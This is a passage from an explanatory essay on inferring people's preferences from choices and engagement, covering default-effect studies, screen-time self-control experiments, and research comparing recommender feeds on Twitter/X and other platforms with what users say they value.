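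Under the opt-in policy, 40% of customers go against the default by agreeing to share their data. Under the opt-out policy, 35% go against it by refusing. Because making an option the default never makes anyone less likely to choose it, all these people would have made the same choice under the other policy. Together they make up 75% of customers, and 40/75 of them, or about 53%, want to share their data. The remaining 25% go along with whatever the default is.

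These figures don't show what the 25% want. The proportion of all customers who want to share their data could be anywhere from 40%, if none of the default-followers do, to 65%, if all of them do. If some customers may do the opposite of whatever the company suggests, Goldin and Reck's formula widens the range to between 5% and 100%.

The example shows that a choice against the default is much better evidence of what someone wants than a choice in line with it. Under the four assumptions, a customer who opted in to sharing her data wants to share it. If sharing was the default and she didn't opt out, there is only a 62% chance (40 in 65) that she would have opted in.

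To estimate what people who follow a default want, Goldin and Reck propose comparing them with similar people who chose against it. This works only if the observer can measure what makes the two groups differ, and it is hard to see how much each person has at stake, which is one likely difference. Another method is to vary how easily people give in to the default in a way that should not affect what they want, such as having some of them memorize a ten-digit number first.

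Goldin and Reck applied their methods to employees whose pension plan enrolled them either automatically or only on request. A sizable majority of those unaffected by the default preferred to enroll, and under plausible assumptions, a majority of all employees did too. Employees likely to leave within two years more often preferred not to enroll than other employees did.

The method can't detect an error that people make under every framing the observer sees. If employees give too little weight to retirement under both pension policies, the method will treat that weight as their preference.

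### How much screen time people would rather avoid

One way to find such a steady error is to let people act against it in advance. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (*Digital Addiction*, 2021) did this in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook and Instagram ads. Participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers call all of this social media, although people also use browsers for many other things.

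They randomized two treatments independently. One group could set daily time limits for each app. These limits took effect the next day, and participants mostly couldn't override them on the spot. Another group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks.

The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Nobody paid participants to set limits, yet 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them into the final weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks of access to the tool. The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day while they lasted. The people who received them still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, so the apps seem to be habit-forming.

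Allcott and colleagues' best-known figure, that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, is an estimate from a model that combines these results. Using the apps today makes people want them more tomorrow, so each lapse leads to further use later. Including this effect over the long run raises the 22 minutes to 48, or 31% of people's initial use. The long-run estimate depends on assumptions, such as that habits fade at a constant rate, but other assumptions mostly gave larger effects.

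The effect could be smaller or larger outside the study. The surveys guided participants in setting limits that matched their ideal screen time, and Allcott and colleagues expect that merely offering the tool would have had a smaller effect. But when they reweighted the sample to resemble the American population, the modeled effect grew.

The 31% average is also a poor guide to any one person, so a recommender that hid a third of everyone's feed would be wrong about many people. In a 2026 policy brief, also titled *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. In the survey before the experiment, about 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones.

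The figure also depends on whether we count the choice a person makes in advance or the one they make while scrolling. Allcott and colleagues define a self-control problem as consuming more today than one would have chosen in advance, so their definition makes the advance choice the standard. Bernheim objects to that standard as a general rule. He writes that many cultures value living in the moment and that people tend to regret having worked too much. He accepts it for addictive drugs, arguing that they disrupt the brain's system for learning what predicts a reward, which is a form of characterization failure.

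Allcott and colleagues have no comparable evidence for phones, but they do have thousands of decisions by participants, who could relax their limits each day for the next and mostly didn't. An assistant that enforces a limit the user has set is following an instruction, but if it imposed one based only on screen time, it would be assuming that the user is like the average participant.

### The rational agent inside the person

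Saying that someone has a self-control problem suggests that they want one thing and a weakness gets in the way. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticized this view in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argued that behavioral welfare economists assume each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants. On this view, the economist's job is to strip away the shell and recover these "latent" preferences.

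The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, separates an empirical and a normative strand in Sugden's case. The empirical strand is that psychology can explain choices without positing an inner rational agent. A customer who sees cake at eye level notices how good it looks and takes it, but if fruit is there instead, she thinks about her health and takes the fruit. The psychology of attention explains both choices in the same way, so there is no reason to call one choice hers and the other a distortion. Sugden (2017), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, calls the concept of latent preference "psychologically ungrounded".

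The normative strand assumes that the customer reasons perfectly. Suppose she must choose among a snack that is healthy and tasty but expensive, one that is tasty and cheap but unhealthy, and one that is cheap and healthy but bland. She cares about all three qualities, but perhaps without giving them exact weights. Better reasoning would not supply the missing weights, so even a perfect reasoner might choose based on how the snacks are arranged on the shelf.

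One could reply that a perfect reasoner would settle on one ranking and keep to it, because people with inconsistent preferences can lose money through a series of trades that each look attractive. Thoma answers that this ranking would still be arbitrary. The actual customer never adopted it, so an economist should not use it to correct her choices.

Of the methods above, Goldin and Reck's estimates for a whole population are the most vulnerable to this criticism, because they assume that every customer prefers one option, including those who follow the default. Goldin and Reck acknowledge the problem and write that a reader who thinks default-followers have no preference worth counting can use only the result for everyone else, which is 53% in the privacy example.

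Sugden proposes an alternative that does not rank the options themselves. His opportunity criterion counts a person as better off whenever she gains options and loses none. If the saver's bank adds Fund B to its menu, she counts as better off whichever fund she buys. The criterion requires no theory of what she really wants, and it suits menu designers.

The criterion helps much less when somebody has to choose from the menu. It can't compare a bank that offers Fund A and cash with one that offers Fund B and cash, because neither menu contains the other. It also ranks a choice of thirty jams above a choice of two, even for a shopper who buys none when offered thirty. An assistant placing an order needs a ranking of funds, which the criterion does not provide.

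### Thoma's defense

Thoma accepts most of this attack but thinks that Bernheim and Rangel's framework survives it. She begins with a dilemma for anyone who relies on latent preferences. If these are actual states of mind, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their better judgment, which is hard to believe. If they are only what a person would prefer under better conditions, they may have little to do with what that person wants now. For example, someone who already knew all publicly available information might have no desire to read, but that doesn't show that he wouldn't benefit from a book today.

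She avoids the problem by starting from desires about the qualities of things, such as taste, health and cost, and treating a choice as one way of adding them up. If the saver picks either fund over cash no matter how the app presents the options, both funds probably serve her desires better than cash on any weighting she would accept. If her choice between A and B changes with the layout, her desires may be too imprecise to rank them, or the evidence may be too weak to show that either choice was a mistake. P* leaves the pair unranked in both cases. This reading doesn't involve an inner agent, and it fits well with Bernheim's doubts about true preferences.

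The defense still assumes that an unvarying choice reflects a person's desires, when it might reflect only habit. Bernheim considers an economist who claims that a man who never orders salad prefers it and avoids it only out of habit. Bernheim argues that if the man wouldn't order salad in any setting, we should question whether the economist has invented the preference. To support the claim, the economist has to identify a setting in which the man would order salad.

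Thoma grants that correcting people's choice of means is a kind of paternalism, and she leaves open whether it is acceptable. Her defense justifies leaving A and B unranked, but it doesn't recover the lost comparisons, and the assistant still has to place an order.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed the less formal test that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". A nudge changes how options appear without removing any. Sunstein explains how he applies the test in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'* (2017).

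Many cases are easy because the person knew what they wanted before the nudge. Luke has heart disease and sometimes forgets his medication, so his doctor sends him text reminders. Ted has been trying to quit smoking, and graphic images on the cigarette packet finally make him stop. Both men would have approved of the nudge in advance, and both are glad of it afterwards.

One of Sunstein's harder cases closely resembles the saver's. George cares about both the environment and money, and he is content with cheap electricity from coal. When the government makes slightly more expensive wind power the default, he doesn't bother to switch back and says he likes the new arrangement. Mary is equally happy with a basic or an expensive health plan, whichever is her default. Sunstein concedes that the test gives no single answer in these cases. It still rules out nudges that people dislike afterwards,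 but to choose among the rest he would look directly at people's welfare or at what informed, active choosers tend to pick.

Sugden replies that people's approval may not last either. In another of Sunstein's examples, Thomas agrees to an operation after his doctor stresses what he could lose without it. Sugden imagines that shortly before the operation, Thomas reads a website that stresses its risks and wishes he had refused. If Thomas's judgment depends on what he last read, asking him does not establish which presentation he should have had.

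Sunstein and Sugden agree that the test works for people who admit to a self-control problem, but they disagree about how common such people are. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, 70% said they had some self-control issue. Sugden objects that the question covered any issue, large or small, and opened by stating that many people believe they have one. He would rather count how many people use tools to restrict themselves. He cites a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, where gamblers used a button to lock themselves out of about 3,000 accounts a week.

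That is roughly one account in 900 each week, compared with the 78% of Allcott and colleagues' participants who set binding limits. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the phone users had volunteered for a study and had help setting their limits. But the experiment is the kind of test Sugden asked for, and it suggests that many people want help limiting their phone use when it is easy to get.

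George's case shows the risk of relying on approval after the fact. If an assistant bought Fund B and asked the saver a month later whether she was happy with it, she might sincerely say yes, but she might have said the same about Fund A. The assistant would learn more by asking her to choose before it buys, once with the returns listed first and once with the companies listed first. If she picked the same fund both times, her choice would at least not depend on the layout. This check is still imperfect because, as Goldin and Reck note, the order in which people see two framings can affect what they choose.

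## How recommender systems estimate what users want

A social media app ranks posts by predicting what a user will do. It may have hundreds of posts to rank whenever she opens it, so it can't ask her to choose under two layouts before showing her each one.

### Predictions, weights and a ranking

For each post, a model trained on past behavior predicts how likely the user is to click, like, reply and so on. The platform multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results, and ranks the posts by their totals. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, give a formula of this kind from leaked TikTok documents. It combines the probability of a like, the probability of a comment, the probability that the user plays the video, and the expected viewing time.

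Suppose an app has two posts to rank (the figures are invented). It predicts a 20% chance that the user will like a friend's holiday photos and a 1% chance that she will reply. For a post attacking a local politician, it predicts a 5% chance of a like and an 8% chance of a reply. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, the photos score 0.21 and the attack scores 0.13. If a reply counts five times as much as a like, the photos score 0.25 and the attack scores 0.45. The order reverses once the weight on replies passes about 2.1, with no change in the posts or the user.

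Facebook made a similar change when it introduced emoji reactions and gave each five times the weight of a thumbs-up. Milli and colleagues report internal evidence that the high weight on the angry reaction led to more misinformation and toxicity. Employees usually choose such weights using experiments, user surveys and their own judgment. Weights can also be negative. According to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, Twitter's 2023 formula gave about +75 to a reply that the post's author engaged with and about −369 to a report. A 1% chance of a report therefore canceled out roughly a 5% chance of such a reply.

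Twitter, now called X, has since replaced much of this hand-built system with a single large model. But a post's score still rises with the chance that the user will like it and falls with the chance that it will make her block someone, according to CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026). *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) also uses a weighted sum, but of a post's scores on 19 values instead of engagement. Each user can set the weight of each value from −1 to 1.

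Milli and colleagues also worked out which engagement weights would serve users best. They call a behavior "value-faithful" if a user does it much more often with content the user would value on reflection than with content the user would value less. If nobody tries to game the system, the best weight for a behavior is proportional to its value-faithfulness divided by the variance of its prediction error. For example, if a like is twice as value-faithful as a click but its prediction error has four times the variance, the click should get twice the weight of the like. To apply this rule, a platform has to know how each behavior relates to what people value, but its logs contain only the behavior.

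### The smart pantry

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes this gap. A system predicts behavior, but its designers want to know the mental state behind it, so they have to work backward from the behavior.

Their example is a pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. It keeps milk in stock and sends samples of new foods that the owner turns out to like. But the owner can't resist Doritos and has been keeping only a few small bags in the house as a compromise. The pantry replaces them with more and more large bags, and the owner ends up eating far more than they want to. The manufacturer wants the owner to be happy enough to recommend the pantry to friends, and has no interest in selling chips. It fails because it treats eating as a measure of liking.

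More data would help the pantry predict how many chips the owner will eat, but it would not show whether they are glad to have eaten them. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues compare this problem to sonar. A submarine crew can convert a sound wave's return time into a distance only because physics explains how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. Likewise, a platform needs a theory of how users' wants lead to clicks before it can infer those wants from the clicks.

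Such a theory also has to cover causes of error other than temptation, such as fatigue. Software that learns to read X-rays usually learns from radiologists' diagnoses, and some studies suggest that radiologists make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift. A program that predicts their diagnoses will also reproduce the errors they make when tired.

Armstrong and Mindermann would call a theory of how users' wants lead to their clicks a planner. Behavior alone can't establish which planner is right, so the proposals below all assume something about how people choose.

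### A user with two systems

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modeled a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. Two systems share control of each user. System 1 is impulsive, and if the current item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next item automatically. If not, system 2, which thinks ahead, decides whether to stay. The model has four parameters:

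- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- q, the "span", is the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more.
- p, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item appeals to system 1.

A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. In the second, system 2 has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to system 1. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W because she gets nothing from it and could have been doing something else. Therefore

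average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

System 2 anticipates both phases, and the user stays away from the platform if her expected welfare is negative.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The user then wants five items on average and gains 2 from each. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

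| Moreishness (p) | Average items viewed | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length would see every step down to the fourth row as an improvement. Sessions reach their maximum of 15 items when p is about 0.909. At that point the user's welfare is exactly zero, and if p rises any further, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the content that maximizes engagement leaves the user with zero welfare.

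She quits at that point only because she correctly predicts how each visit will go. If she underestimated how long she would stay, she would keep opening the app after it started making her worse off, and the platform would not get even this late warning.

### When engagement and welfare rise together

Longer sessions can also mean that users are better off. If p is zero and the platform raises q from 0.8 to 0.9, sessions double from 5 items to 10 and welfare doubles from 10 to 20.

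Session lengths can't show which kind of change has taken place, because the formula for length gives the same result when p and q are swapped. With q at 0.8 and p at 0.6, a user views 6.5 items on average and her welfare is 8.5. With q at 0.6 and p at 0.8, she still views 6.5 items on average, but her welfare is 1. The whole distribution of session lengths is also the same in both cases, so recording more sessions would not fix this failure of identification, which is like those in inverse reinforcement learning.

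Moreishness isn't always harmful either, because content that hooks people may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that v = 3 + 0.8p in the example from the table. Welfare then climbs from 10 to 11 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. After that it falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.93 and sessions average almost 19 items. Engagement rises throughout, so it is a good guide to welfare only until p reaches 0.5.

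Even without temptation, higher engagement can mean lower welfare. If a platform replaces one short repair video with a long series that gets to the point slowly, q might rise from 0.8 to 0.9 while v falls from 3 to 1.5. Sessions would then double to 10 items, but welfare would halve to 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can be worse for the user than the best available content only if it is more moreish, or if it has a longer span and a lower value. If nothing on a platform is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare.

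A platform can look beyond session length for signs that users are hooked rather than interested. It can survey users after short and long sessions, or check whether fewer people visit as the remaining users stay longer. It can also suggest a break. Users who are still interested will carry on, but those who are only hooked get a chance to leave, so many departures right after a break suggest moreish content.

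The model leaves out the habit-forming effect that Allcott and colleagues found. It also defines the user's welfare only by system 2 preferences, a normative assumption that Kleinberg and colleagues adopt openly.

Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) note in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that a platform that stops maximizing engagement needs something else to maximize. Three proposals try to estimate the value behind the engagement, each using a different kind of extra evidence.

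### A button that people rarely press

Some behaviors are better evidence of what users value than others. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, based their estimate on the "See less often" button, which Twitter users could press on notifications about recommended tweets. They assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. They call such an act an anchor because they fix its meaning in advance and use it to interpret the other behaviors.

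As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose that people who open a notification they don't value press the button 2% of the time. Among opened notifications that also got a reply, people pressed it only 0.1% of the time. Since only people who didn't value the notification press the button, 0.1/2, or 5%, of the notifications that got a reply weren't valued. A reply therefore indicates a 95% chance that the user valued the notification.

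The 2% is difficult to estimate because nobody can observe which notifications people valued. Milli, Belli and Hardt needed to know how often people open notifications they don't value. They used notifications that Twitter had sent at random and assumed that people valued none of them. They also assumed that people valued half of the notifications chosen by Twitter's algorithm. They call this step a heuristic and acknowledge its main danger, which is that an algorithm trained to get clicks may get more of them for reasons unrelated to value.

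They fitted the model to three days of data from millions of users. If the estimated chance that a user valued a notification started at 50%, a click on it raised the estimate to 65%, following a link in the tweet raised it to 84%, and a reply raised it to 93%. The model can also evaluate combinations of behaviors, which a weighted sum can't do. Spending a long time in the app was strong evidence that a user valued the notification if she had opened the app from it, but not if she was already in the app when she clicked on it.

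An earlier version of the model gave much stranger results, including only a 32% chance that users who followed a link valued the notification. It left out the fact that people usually open a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it, so opening looked like a sign of dislike. Adding that connection fixed the problem. But Milli, Belli and Hardt judged the final model by whether its estimates were in the order they expected, and they had used the same expectations to revise it. Comparing the estimates with users' survey answers, as they recommend, would be a stronger test.

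The 93% for replies may also be too high. The method assumes that among people who open a notification they don't value, those who reply are as likely as the others to press the button. But someone who replies in anger may be too busy arguing to press it, and the model would then count the missing press as evidence that they valued the tweet. The model would also overrate content that people regret an hour later, because few will go back to press the button.

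### Whether people come back

If someone regrets a session an hour later, that regret may still affect whether they return the next week. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) therefore estimate value from the timing of people's visits. They assume that a tempting session makes a person more likely to return for a short while, whereas a useful one raises that likelihood by less but for longer.

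In their model, a session that took place t days ago adds

α₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂t)

to the rate at which the user now visits. (The model doesn't fix the unit of time, and days are used here for illustration.) α₁ depends on how moreish the session was and α₂ on how useful it was. β₁ and β₂ determine how quickly the two effects fade, and β₁ is the larger. If β₁ is 4, β₂ is 1 and both α's are 0.3, impulse contributes 1.2 visits a day right after the session and usefulness contributes 0.3. A day later, impulse contributes only 0.02 and usefulness 0.11.

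Agarwal and colleagues prove that a platform with enough data can recover both effects from the timing of a user's visits, as long as the effects fade at different rates and the user has seen sufficiently varied content. The platform can then rank items by their usefulness to her. The proof also requires that what she sees does not depend on when she visited before. Many real feeds would violate this condition because they adapt to each visit.

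The tests used only simulated users whose behavior followed the model exactly. When the two effects faded at the same rate, the method could not separate a user's taste for moreish content from her taste for useful content. Even with different rates, the method needs a lot of data. One experiment used 1,024 records of 1,000 sessions each to estimate the tastes of a single simulated user. A person who opened an app 20 times a day would take about 140 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from people who behave very similarly, but this makes the estimate less personal.

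Even with unlimited data, the theorem identifies only a fast effect and a slow one. Calling the slow one usefulness is an assumption, because a habit can also fade slowly, as it did in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. Agarwal and colleagues say that they do not model long-term addiction, so their method could count a compulsive user's daily visits as evidence of value. It could also undervalue a service that solves a problem for good, such as a housing site, because someone who finds a flat there has little reason to return.

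### Temptation, enrichment and the alternatives

A rating gives more direct evidence than a return visit, because people usually think before they rate something. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, combine ratings with choices. In their model, every item has an enrichment u, which is its real worth to the user, and a temptation v, which is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest choice score,

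λ_C u + (1 − λ_C)v,

and her rating depends on a feedback score,

λ_F u + (1 − λ_F)v.

The crucial assumption is that λ_F is greater than λ_C, so enrichment counts for more when people rate than when they choose.

The man who says he likes documentaries but watches talent shows fits this model well. Suppose λ_C is 0.25 and λ_F is 0.75, and a talent show has a choice score of 7 and a feedback score of 5 for him. The only values that fit both scores are an enrichment of 4 and a temptation of 8. If λ_C and λ_F were equal, the two scores would always be the same, and his ratings would add no information beyond his choices.

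The streaming service now knows that the talent show does little for him, but recommending the most enriching program may not help, because he might not watch it. One of the researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there were fewer other things to do. The model therefore includes an outside option, which is whatever the user could do instead. The table gives invented figures for three programs and two outside options for this man.

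| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Nature series | 6 | 5 | 5.25 |
| Talent show | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Scrolling on his phone | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Going to bed | 9 | 1 | 3 |

If he would otherwise be on his phone, he will ignore the documentary and scroll, which gives an enrichment of 1. The service does best to suggest the nature series, which he will watch, giving an enrichment of 6. But if he would otherwise go to bed, any of the three programs will keep him up, so the service does best to recommend nothing. Longer lists can also do harm. If the service adds the talent show beside the nature series, he will choose the talent show.

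Anwar and colleagues prove that a service that knows all these quantities, including how likely each outside option is, can simply recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment each time. That expectation includes what the user will get if he turns the item down.

A real service has to estimate these quantities from users' choices and ratings, and has to ask users how worthwhile their time away from the platform is. The estimation method assumes that the enrichment of outside options is unrelated to those options' choice scores. This fits poorly with the model, in which enrichment is part of the choice score. The two can be unrelated only if temptation offsets enrichment, or if enrichment doesn't affect choice.

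In simulations with 1,000 users, the method produced more enrichment than ranking by enrichment, temptation, ratings or clicks alone. It also outperformed them in a test based on MovieLens, a collection of 32 million movie ratings. But MovieLens doesn't record which movies people saw recommended and passed over, so Anwar and colleagues simulated those choices. They also assumed that the ratings reflect only enrichment, and tested the method on users whose tastes they had estimated with their own model. The results show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not whether real viewers satisfy them.

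Ratings may also be misleading. A man who wants to be someone who watches documentaries might rate them highly even if they bore him, and the model would count that as enrichment. The method is better suited to services like Netflix, where people pick what to watch, than to social feeds, where people see a post before they can reject it.

Anwar and colleagues suggest that a platform could let people choose at the start between this system and an engagement-based one. They expect everyone to choose theirs, because the part of a person that cares about long-term goals would make the decision. That seems too confident, since many of Allcott and colleagues' participants were content with their phone use, and some might prefer a feed based on what they click.

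## What happens when feeds are compared with what users say they value

Agarwal, Anwar and their colleagues tested their models mainly with simulated choices. A more direct check is to ask real people whether they want what is in their feeds.

### Twitter with and without ranking

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's feed with what 806 American users said they wanted in February 2023. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and rated each one, partly on whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter.

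That question matters because the chronological feed reflects only whom people choose to follow. If the ranked feed is angrier, that may be because people who follow a columnist prefer her angriest tweets and have no way to ask Twitter for only those.

The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much the ratings of chronological tweets varied.

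| Rating by participants | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Author's hostility toward political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's view of the opposing side after reading | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's view of their own side after reading | +0.08 SD |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
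| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 SD would make the average ranked tweet angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones.

Participants wanted the ranked tweets slightly more overall, so engagement is some evidence of what people want. But they wanted the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological one. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so a company that looked only at time spent would have missed the result for political tweets.

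The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covered only one point in time. The algorithm also influences the chronological feed, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them.

### Schwartz's values on X

A person's opinion of a single tweet may be weak evidence of their broader goals. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared feeds with those goals directly. They recruited 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They measured how each person ranked Schwartz's 19 values and had a language model score posts for the same values. They then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the "For You"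 feed, which X ranks by algorithm.

The correlation used to compare these rankings is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when they are exact opposites. Posts from followed accounts matched users' values fairly well, with a correlation of 0.30. X's selection from those posts correlated negatively with those values, at −0.15. It gave the biggest boost to posts that expressed conformity to rules, societal security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring and dependability.

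The table breaks the results down by party.

| Correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values users thought X promoted | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Values linked to their reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values linked to their likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values linked to their replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues repeated the study and again found a mismatch for Democrats (−0.20), but they found a slight match for Republicans (0.04). The difference between the parties therefore seems reliable, but the claim that X's feed conflicts with Republicans' values does not.

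As the article describes the calculation behind the −0.15, each value has one promotion figure for the whole sample, and the researchers compared that single list with each person's priorities. The result shows that X's general pattern of promotion conflicted with what most participants valued, not that X learned what each person valued and served them the opposite. If Republicans put more weight on tradition and security, a feed that promotes those values will suit them better whatever they click on, which may explain the party difference.

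### What a reply means

Epstein and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how people respond to posts they dislike. They recorded participants' likes, reposts and replies for 24 hours after collecting the feeds. People liked and reposted content that fit their values, but the posts they replied to fit much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative.

Replies made up only 6.8% of these interactions. But in the code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. As a rough illustration, if each of the other interactions counted as one like, replies would supply about two-thirds of the total weight. A Democrat who argued with posts they found offensive could therefore lead X to show them more such posts, which they might also reply to.

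The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers had 961 interactions from 149 people, so 6.8% is about 65 replies, divided between the parties. The weight of 27 also dates from the year before they collected the feeds. They write that the explanation still needs a causal test with more data.

404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes a response from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who confirmed that the algorithm had once favored replies but wrote that "this is no longer true." According to Bier, predicted replies had been the largest source of ragebait (posts that provoke people into angry responses), and X knew that angry replies led people to see more of it. In July 2026 the company made predicted replies count 15 times as much when the post came from a friend. Bier said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude,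 but the post that 404 Media quotes gives no data. His account makes the study's explanation more believable, but it also means the study may describe a feed that no longer exists.

An angry reply can also be consistent with the writer's values. Someone who values tolerance acts on that value by arguing with a post that mocks refugees. If the reply is counted as approval, the inferred value is the opposite of the person's actual value, much like the reversed goals in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. X's change uses context to reduce this error, since a reply to a friend is more likely to be friendly.

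Counting every angry reply as a vote against such posts would also cause errors. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* cites research in which some people wanted to see misinformation so they could understand what their friends and family were reading and talk to them about it.

### Letting people set the ranking

If engagement is ambiguous, a platform can ask people what they want and rank by their answers. Milli and colleagues simulated this with tweets they had collected. Each participant had rated about 20 tweets, and the researchers built a feed from the ten that the person most wanted to see. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile, and it made readers happier.

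*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* tested its value-based ranking in two experiments. A language model scored every post from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's values. In the first experiment, 141 people filled in Schwartz's questionnaire and then saw two unlabeled versions of their own X feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. Each person did this for four values. They identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The rate was 90% when the value was care for nature but only 47% when it was interpersonal conformity.

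In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves, using a slider for each value. They recognized their own feed 72.6% of the time if they had moved one slider and 61.5% if they had moved more than one. Both experiments tested whether people could tell the feeds apart, but not which feed they would rather read.

The researchers then compared the two rankings for the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders. Across 188 feeds, the average rank correlation between the slider-based order and X's order was 0.06. Ties aside, the two rankings put a random pair of posts in the same order about 53% of the time. The researchers conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. That is a fair description, but it is a weaker criticism of X than it sounds, because sorting posts alphabetically would also give a correlation near zero. X had also already selected all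 the posts, and people want posts for reasons other than values, such as who wrote them.

In the same experiment, people's slider settings correlated only 0.39, on average, with their own questionnaire scores. Someone may value personal security and still not want to read about burglaries. This affects how we should read Epstein and colleagues' study, because a feed can differ from a person's questionnaire answers and still match what they want to see.

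### Asking more carefully

Sliders work best for people who already know what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried interviews instead. They asked 400 people to describe in writing a feed they would like, drawn from posts on Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds. Half then answered a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, its topics and the kind of posts they enjoyed. The other half wrote a second description with fuller instructions. Everyone then compared the feed built from their first description with the one built from their interview or second description.

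Among the people interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, 29% the one based on their first description, and 23% had no preference. Fuller instructions made little difference, with 33% preferring the second feed and 28% the first. The interview seems to have worked by raising details that people had left out. One participant had asked for sports news and got mostly soccer. When the interviewer asked which leagues mattered, the participant named three American leagues and mixed martial arts, and liked the new feed much better.

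The 48% shows that a stated preference depends on how someone asks for it. It doesn't show that people prefer such a feed to an engagement-based one, because Popowski and colleagues compared it only with the participant's own first description. The interview may also have changed people's standards. Participants who had been interviewed rated even the posts in their first feed lower than the other group did.

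People also forget about settings once they have made them. Compass (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) is a browser extension that asks about preferences while a person watches YouTube Shorts. For example, if someone dislikes a video game clip after watching several, Compass suggests a preference for avoiding video games. It then steers the feed by simulating viewing behavior and by adding or removing videos directly.

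In a ten-day trial with 15 people from a university, eight used Compass and seven used a version that left them to open a settings page on their own. The Compass users refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times each. The other group made one refinement in total, and one member forgot the system existed. Videos that matched what people had asked to see made up 49.3% of the feed and 58.7% of viewing time with Compass, compared with 20.3% and 21.0% without it. The amount of unwanted content did not differ significantly between the groups.

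Some of this improvement was built in, because Compass inserted 107 matching videos directly. Each group had only seven or eight people, so the percentages are also very uncertain, and Barua and colleagues call their results suggestive.

### Twenty people who already had a gap

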